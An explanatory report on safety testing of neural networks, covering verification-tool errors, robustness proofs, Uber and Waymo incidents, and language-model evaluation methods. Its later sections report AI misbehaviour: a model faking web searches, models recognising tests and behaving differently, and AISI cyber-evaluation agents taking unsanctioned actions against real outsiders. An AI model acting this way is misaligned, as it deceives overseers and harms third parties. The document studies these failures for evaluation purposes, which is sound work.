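A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and 58 from nnenum. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in how the tool wrote out its counterexamples.

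Some errors in verification tools are hard to notice. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the benchmark's creators removed images for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose incorrect tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its result needs independent confirmation. For a safety case, a team should run at least two separately written tools, and preferably obtain proofs that a simple program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

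Rounding is a more subtle source of error. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two computers that order the operations differently can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network and input, which matters if the margin is close to zero.

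The solver can also make rounding errors. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is much slower. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates if it exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance. A requirement could then hold as written but fail within the tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input limits, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot be used to prove another tool wrong. Ladner and colleagues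 note that the standard software also rounds, so how borderline cases are classified still depends on that software's arithmetic.

A team can reduce the problem by proving a margin greater than the largest rounding error its hardware could cause. In the two-neuron example, the margin of 5 is more than enough. Some tools account for rounding directly, and PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. The proof still applies only to the exact weights in the file, so if engineers compress the network to fit a smaller chip, they need a new proof.

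### Why camera images are harder

For ACAS Xu, a region can include every distance and angle in a wide range. For a network that takes images, the region is usually a tiny neighbourhood of one chosen image, and the network must give the same answer for every image in it. Researchers call this requirement local robustness.

The vision transformer benchmark allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by one brightness level out of 255. This gives up to 3^3072 different images, a number with 1,466 digits, all of which would look the same to a person. A single proof therefore covers far more images than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover larger changes to the scene, such as added rain. Proof time grows quickly as the allowed change increases. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove robustness to changes of 0.01 and four hours for changes of 0.1.

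The images chosen for verification are again a sample. One group of networks in the 2026 competition had been trained to make proofs easier. The best of them classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove for 66.0% of the 10,000 that changes of up to two brightness levels would not alter the correct answer. The 66.0% is an estimate for photographs like these, with the usual limits of a sampled test. Even if a team proved its network robust on 1,000 randomly drawn runway images, it could not claim that the network works on every runway image.

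Ideally, a proof would cover "every image of a runway in rain", but no simple formula describes that set. Researchers have tried to get closer to such a proof by describing images with a few meaningful numbers.

If a change in lighting multiplies every pixel by the same factor, a tester can add a first layer to the network that applies this factor to a chosen image. The solver then needs to check a range of values for only one number, for example 0.8 to 1.2, instead of for thousands of pixels. The proof assumes the light changes evenly, which is wrong for shadows, headlights and glare.

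The MetaRoom benchmark does something similar for a camera moving through a room. It uses a detailed 3D scan to calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves forwards or turns. Of 100 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that the network recognised the object in 93, found counterexamples in six and left one unsolved. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm in either direction or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement in such steps would take 50,000 proofs, even without any turning. The results also assume that the scan is accurate and nothing in the room moves.

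**Sensor models.** In Yang and Rinard's simulated road, two numbers, offset and angle, determine the whole image, so verification doesn't depend on chosen images. A tool can divide the ranges of offset and angle into small tiles and bound the pixel values in each, so a finite number of proofs can cover the domain. The proofs apply in practice only as far as the real camera and road match the formula that generates the images.

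For sensors that report a few numbers instead of an image, the model can be a range of possible errors. Julian and Kochenderfer included sensor error in their collision analysis and still obtained proofs. If the analysis allows any error within the range at each moment, it covers long runs of errors in the same direction, which were extremely unlikely to occur in the simulated truck tests. It does not cover a sensor that stops reporting or whose errors exceed the range.

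When no formula exists for the images, researchers can train a generative network to draw them. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws the view from the car behind. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verification tool α,β-CROWN treats the two networks as one with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. Of 21 cases, it proved eight, found counterexamples for 12 and left one unsolved. Each case covers only a small range of the five inputs.

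In a similar benchmark for an aircraft steering along a taxiway, two numbers give the aircraft's position and heading, and two more vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The requirement was that the steering output stays close to a simpler formula, so the proofs don't show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Another benchmark used a generator to slant handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64.

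These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, which is closer to what a safety requirement needs than a box of nearly identical images. But a generator trained on images without rain is unlikely to produce rain, and even one trained on rainy runways may miss how drops collect on a particular lens. The team would have to look for such gaps by comparing generated images with real ones, and this comparison would cover only a sample.

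## Evidence from deployed systems that met untested conditions

Proofs, coverage figures and estimated failure rates depend on the domain that engineers specified, and they do not apply if the system meets something outside it. A deployed system may fail in a condition that its developers never listed, one they listed but did not test, or one they tested. Investigators can usually establish whether the developers had thought of the condition, but finding out whether anyone had tested it is harder because companies rarely publish their test suites.

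### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the car's operating domain. Uber had limited its tests in the area to routes it had mapped in advance and speeds of up to 45 mph. It excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but allowed driving at night.

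The crash happened within all of these limits. The road was dry and lit, and Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. A count of roads, speeds and weather conditions would have shown this part of the domain as thoroughly covered.

None of those parameters describes what pedestrians do. The software could recognise pedestrians, but the NTSB found that its design did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman in Tempe as one. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly lost track of where she was heading.

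| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
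| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

By then, avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software also suppressed braking for one second in such emergencies, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the human operator take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The missing condition explains why the software failed, but the death also depended on the operator not catching the error.

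Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving, and Uber trained them on a closed course to watch for such people. The test drives had therefore included this condition, but the design still didn't account for it. Earlier crash records didn't reveal this gap. In 37 previous crashes and incidents, the test cars had hit only a bollard and a parked car, and in most of the others another vehicle had hit the test car. Uber could have found the gap by comparing its operators' training scenarios with the list of movements the software could predict.

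### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In late 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

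Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused the problem before the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and should move.

Waymo had clearly considered school buses, since the software had special rules for them. The filing does not describe how Waymo tested the August release. If a test ended as soon as the car stopped, the car would have passed, and a coverage tool would have counted "stopped school bus" as covered. The fault is best described as poor handling of a known condition, although Waymo may not have tested the combination of a stopped bus and a car that seems to be blocking it.

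According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, which quotes NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. None of those miles could have revealed a fault that first appeared in the August release. This also supports Littlewood's advice to restart the count of failure-free operation after every change.

Through its monitoring, Waymo found the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations, including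 one on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

In a later case in Austin, the immediate cause was instead a remote assistant's wrong answer. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

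To find this failure before deployment, testers would have had to include the assistant in the system under test and check what happens after a wrong answer. Tests of the network alone would have missed it, because the car would have stopped when it should.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to determine whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry has yet to establish whether the later violations came from the original fault, from wrong answers by assistants or from something else.

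### Floodwater and freeway roadworks

Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 involved conditions that the cars could not handle safely. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as a failure to stop on faster roads after detecting such water. The software already looked for deep water, so this was not a "novelty" in EASA's sense. The filing doesn't describe any tests, so Waymo may have tested the detector without testing what the car does next at higher speeds.

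The freeway case involved at least two faults. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to the software failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would fix only the first fault, because a car that recognises a construction zone can still enter it to avoid another hazard.

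Waymo stopped driving on freeways, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

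### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. A neural network examined photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, which can lead to blindness. Google had tested the network's accuracy on images that were good enough to grade, and the system refused to grade the rest. This image-quality check caught most of the problems but created difficulties for patients.

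In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 images and Google's system rejected 393 of them, or 21%. Few of the clinics had a room that could be made dark, so patients' pupils often stayed too small for a clear photograph. Google had built a check for poor images, but the input domain it specified was narrower than everyday conditions in the clinics. Even a correct accuracy figure for gradable images would exclude about one in five of the images nurses submitted.

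Rejecting an image is safer than giving a wrong diagnosis, but the patient might then have to travel to a specialist or go without screening. The 21% figure is also useful because it measures how much of real use falls outside a specified domain. Comparable figures for cars are hard to find.

### Crash rates inside the domain

Waymo's failures have to be weighed against a good crash record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison of 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's rate of vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and its rate of intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated was 91% lower (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types they examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

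Even at the lower end of the first interval, human drivers had nearly eight times as many of these crashes per mile. The insurance institute's study, described earlier, also found a much lower crash rate than for human drivers. Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

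These results do not contradict the investigations, because a comparison of crashes counts any journey without a collision as a success. None of the violations in Waymo's school-bus recall caused a collision, and Waymo says the same of the November incident on Route 101.

The peer-reviewed study covers only miles driven on surface streets up to January 2025, so it is not evidence about the August 2025 software or about driving passengers on freeways, which Waymo began later that year. A regulator could reasonably accept the evidence for city streets and still ban the same cars from freeways, as California has done.

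### What incident records leave out

The number of reported cases is a poor guide to which conditions cause the most failures, since whether an incident becomes public depends partly on whether someone was in a position to notice it. The bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, which made the violation easy to prove. A car that comes too close to a cyclist on a quiet street may leave no public record. Schools and journalists may also watch more closely for a type of violation once it has made the news.

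Raw accident counts can also rise while a system improves. The Los Angeles Times reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, although the overall rate per mile fell.

Miles are usually the wrong measure of exposure to a particular condition. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week, so the 12 school-bus citations over seven weeks amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A tester needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met. The violation rate was at least 1.2% if they met 1,000, and at least 0.012% if they met 100,000. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the recall filing doesn't give that rate or the rate for Waymo's cars.

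Not every collision is evidence of a gap in testing. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a Waymo car that hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The car may have been going too fast for a street so close to a school, or it may be that no reasonable driver could have stopped in time. To determine which, an investigator would need to know the car's speed and when the child became visible.

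The neural network's share of a failure is also hard to separate from the surrounding system's. At Tempe, a rule for handling changed classifications discarded information the sensors had collected. Better coverage of the network's inputs would have helped only if the testers had also checked how the rest of the software used the network's outputs.

### Restricting operation and checking inputs in use

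The quickest response to an untested condition is to keep the system away from it. After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted its cars at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Those restrictions were apparently not enough, because in May, according to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars kept entering flooded streets.

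Restricting a system to a domain works only if someone or something can tell when the system is about to leave it. Uber's software could not start driving the car outside a mapped route, but Uber relied on its operators to enforce the weather limits. A map can include planned roadworks, but a sudden flood or a police officer slowing traffic has to be recognised on the spot.

Run-time monitors check inputs while the system is in use. A monitor can compare measured conditions, such as visibility, with the written operational design domain (ODD), or it can estimate whether an image resembles the training data. The second kind of check can miss a large share of unfamiliar images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from another collection, TinyImageNet. They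 set each check to accept 95% of the familiar images. A simple check based on the network's confidence wrongly accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar images. Their method, which slightly altered each image and rescaled the network's scores before measuring confidence, wrongly accepted 4.3%.

Both checks still rejected 5% of the familiar images. At ten images a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car could not simply brake at each one. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real problem. The 4.3% miss rate applies only to those two image collections, and it could be much higher for subtler differences, such as slightly deeper water on a familiar street.

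Such a monitor might not have helped in the driving cases. It might not have flagged a person crossing a lit street as unusual, and in the flood case the car had already detected the water. Checks on inputs are most useful for conditions that the developers left out. When the system responds badly to something it recognises, engineers need a check on its actions, such as a separate rule that keeps the car stationary while a bus's stop arm is out.

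### Turning incidents into tests

Developers can add each incident to the test suite, but replaying it exactly tests only one point in the input domain. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for jaywalking and brake without the one-second delay. It then replayed the crash in simulation. The new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the failure in that situation, but much weaker evidence that the software would brake in time for a person walking faster or crossing at another angle.

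Volvo, which built the car, tested more of the surrounding domain. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so Volvo simulated what that system would have done in 20 versions of the crash with different walking speeds and crossing angles. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. A team correcting the school-bus fault could vary how long the bus waits, which lane the car is in, whether other drivers pass and what the remote assistant answers.

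Incidents that engineers used to design a correction are weak evidence that it works, for the same reason that training images make poor test images. A team could hold back some incidents until the correction is finished and then test it on those. For the freeway recall, it would be best to hold back all the incidents from one day, because the seven entries on 18 May were probably not independent.

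## Language models: testing without a fully specified input domain

No document lists the conditions under which a general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, must be safe, whereas Uber and Waymo could list the roads, speeds and weather in which their cars were meant to drive. People use the same language model to draft letters, ask about medicines and write software, and companies build it into products its developer has never seen.

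Language models are not unusual in how many possible inputs they have. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 100,000^100, or 10^500, prompts of 100 tokens. That is far fewer than the number of possible greyscale images in the earlier example, and most of the prompts are gibberish, just as most of the images are static. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain.

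Testers can often describe what matters in an image with a few quantities, such as distance and visibility, but nobody has a comparable list for text. Testers could start with language, topic and length, but changing one word can turn a question about treating a poisoning into a question about causing one. Two prompts that match on all three may therefore need opposite answers.

Unlike the fog a braking network encounters, prompts can also be chosen to cause a failure. A user may spend days looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave and then publish it. A prompt that almost never occurred during testing could then arrive thousands of times a day.

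When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, its input also includes files, the tools' results and its own earlier steps. If each of 100 tool calls could return just two results that matter, a single prompt could lead to 2^100, or about 10^30, different histories.

### What evaluators use in place of a domain

Without a fully specified input domain, evaluators of language models rely on usage policies, lists of harms, threat models and samples of real conversations. Neuron coverage does not replace a specified domain, since harmless typos raised it about as much as errors did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

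A usage policy, which states what people may not do with a model, resembles an operational design domain (ODD) but has the opposite effect on testing. Uber's testers could leave out heavy rain because Uber had excluded it from the ODD. If a developer forbids requests for help with weapons, some people will still make them and the model has to refuse, so those requests are among the most important to test.

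A list of harms describes unacceptable outputs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) list the 19 categories they track at OpenAI. Eleven are types of content, such as extremism or help with violent wrongdoing, and eight are types of misconduct by the model, such as lying about its use of tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its categories of severe risk from the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. In the general form of a safety requirement, such lists help define the condition C but not the domain D. A test suite with one prompt per category would cover the whole list but show very little about whether the model meets the requirement across D.

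A threat model specifies who might cause harm, what they want and what access they have. This narrows D to the inputs one kind of user would send, so the test results apply only to that kind of user. A model that refuses harmful requests prepared in advance may still comply when someone rewords each request after a refusal.

Real conversations give testers a distribution of inputs instead of a fully specified domain. They include uses that nobody at the laboratory would have thought to list, but they leave out uses that have not yet occurred.

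### Replaying real conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well past conversations predict a new model's behaviour. They took conversations between users and an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, used as the test oracle, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

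Their main experiments let some conditions vary and held others fixed:

| Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Language, topic and length | Vary as in the sampled conversations |
| Number of earlier turns | Varies |
| New replies per conversation | One |
| Product | ChatGPT only, without business accounts, coding agents or other companies' products |
| Users | Only those who allow OpenAI to use their data; no employees or temporary chats |
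| Attached files | None |
| Tools | Available, but not in exactly the same environment as in real use |

A forecast from these conversations is therefore not evidence of how the model will behave when a company supplies its own documents. It is also weak evidence about damage that builds up over several replies, although the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns in early trials.

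When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of the categories. On those, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had changed their software after the model's release. They compared replay with assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a team deciding on a release doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

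The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real environment. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A test can therefore contain the right conversations and still give misleading results because the model's tools behave differently than they do in real use.

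Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' results in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model had to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitator could use the original session, the matching code and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the imitator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

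Replay also makes it less likely that the model will recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that doesn't arise with a runway camera. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A test suite should therefore also vary whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

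Researchers outside the laboratories can't see private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, which volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The method worked much less well for agents. In a similar analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so the data contain little that resembles a long task.

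Replaying conversations is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous test prompts

A laboratory may test a language model on only a thousand of the billions of prompts it will receive once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to bridge this gap using the probability that a prompt x produces the unwanted behaviour, which it calls the elicitation probability, p(x). A pass or fail result leaves this probability out. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, a prompt that it refuses today may produce the behaviour on the thousandth attempt.

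Let Q(n) be the level of p that only one prompt in n reaches. For a deployment with n prompts, Q(n) is roughly the p of the most dangerous one. The researchers convert it to a score and assume that, for large n, the score lies on a straight line against the logarithm of n:

> score = −log(−log Q(n))
>
> log(1/n) = a × score + b

They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten most dangerous test prompts. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

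Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous prompt has one of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
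| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

An unwanted output can also become likely across many prompts that each rarely produce one. The chance of at least one unwanted output from n prompts is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p(x)). For 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted output, this is 63%.

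The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 requests per substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

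Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each and looked for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

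The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments, where the same model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to hold for billions of prompts, but it can hold only if the most dangerous prompts are stronger versions of those already tested. If a particular rare phrase makes the model misbehave, and similar phrases have no effect, the ten worst test prompts give no evidence of the problem. Subset simulation has the same weakness.

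### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a much simpler version of the problem, for which they could check the answers. They used eight distributions of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and three small models with one, two and four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

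The researchers obtained the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random texts. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in that many texts, so even the "true" values for the rarest tokens could easily be off by a factor of two.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, concentrating on texts that make the token more likely. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary texts, so they don't need to find a text that produces the token.

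The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal state for each text into two parts and recombines the parts from different texts. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in one text out of 10,000. If the parts are independent, both are extreme in one text out of 100 million. A sample of 65,536 texts would almost certainly contain no such text, but about six or seven examples of each extreme part, which is enough to estimate the token's probability roughly. The estimate will be wrong if the parts tend to be extreme together, or if one being extreme prevents the other from being extreme.

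Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than this one, and all of these beat ordinary sampling. The fourth method, which fits a bell curve to a difference in scores, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. To score an estimate q of a true probability p, Wu and Hilton used

> p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, but the formula is undefined when the estimate q is zero, as it often was. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have.

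*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It also introduced a method that works much like subset simulation but varies the model's internal state instead of the text. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the best existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could score better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws internal states from a fitted distribution, so its estimate may include states that no text could produce.

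None of these results applies directly to a deployed model. The random texts had independently chosen tokens, and the "behaviour" was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Wu and Hilton also suggest replacing a specified domain with a distribution so broad that every possible input has some probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But if all 100-token prompts are equally likely, each has a probability of 10^-500. Catastrophes could then be far rarer than one in a billion under that distribution and still be easy for an attacker to cause.

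### Searching for different kinds of failure

Evaluators can also search directly for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. A search that rewards only finding failures may also return many versions of one prompt, just as adaptive stress testing returned many similar collisions.

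One remedy is to reward variety by dividing prompts into cells, for example by type of harm, style of request and language, and keeping the most effective prompt found in each. With 20 harms, 20 styles and 10 languages, there are 4,000 cells. A filled cell is stronger evidence here than in an ordinary coverage count because it contains the most effective prompt the search found there, rather than just any prompt. The evaluator still chooses the cells, so no cell covers a style of attack that nobody listed.

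Testers can find new cells in real conversations. OpenAI has AI judges review past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, work out whether the model caused it, and group the cases by theme. This can reveal types of misbehaviour missing from the list, but only if they upset the user, so it would miss a false answer that pleased them.

### Ten of 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent and alike, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15%.

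They were not alike. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, and the models differed greatly:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% figure therefore depends on how many runs each model had, and it doesn't describe any single model. The last row combines five models with an average of about nine runs each, and nine clean runs of one model are too few to rule out a rate of 28% for that model.

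The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the true intervals are wider. For example, if every three runs of Mythos 5 counted as only one independent run, its interval would be the one for 3 out of 14, or about 5% to 51%.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

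A newer version of Mythos 5 would need new runs, as Littlewood recommends for any changed program. The interval would not apply if the filters were on, if the prompt were correct every time, or if the agents had a task such as booking travel. Without internet access, the agents could not have taken these actions, though they might have misbehaved in other ways. Other conditions could also raise the rate, for instance if the agent worked for a week instead of a few hours.

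Testing each combination of conditions separately would take many more runs. Seven models, two networks and three settings that can each be on or off (internet access, filters and a correct prompt) make 112 combinations. By the 3/N rule, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 300 runs without a failure per combination, or 33,600 in total. The result still matters because a single case refutes a requirement that an agent never act against outsiders.

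### What laboratories say about the range of conditions

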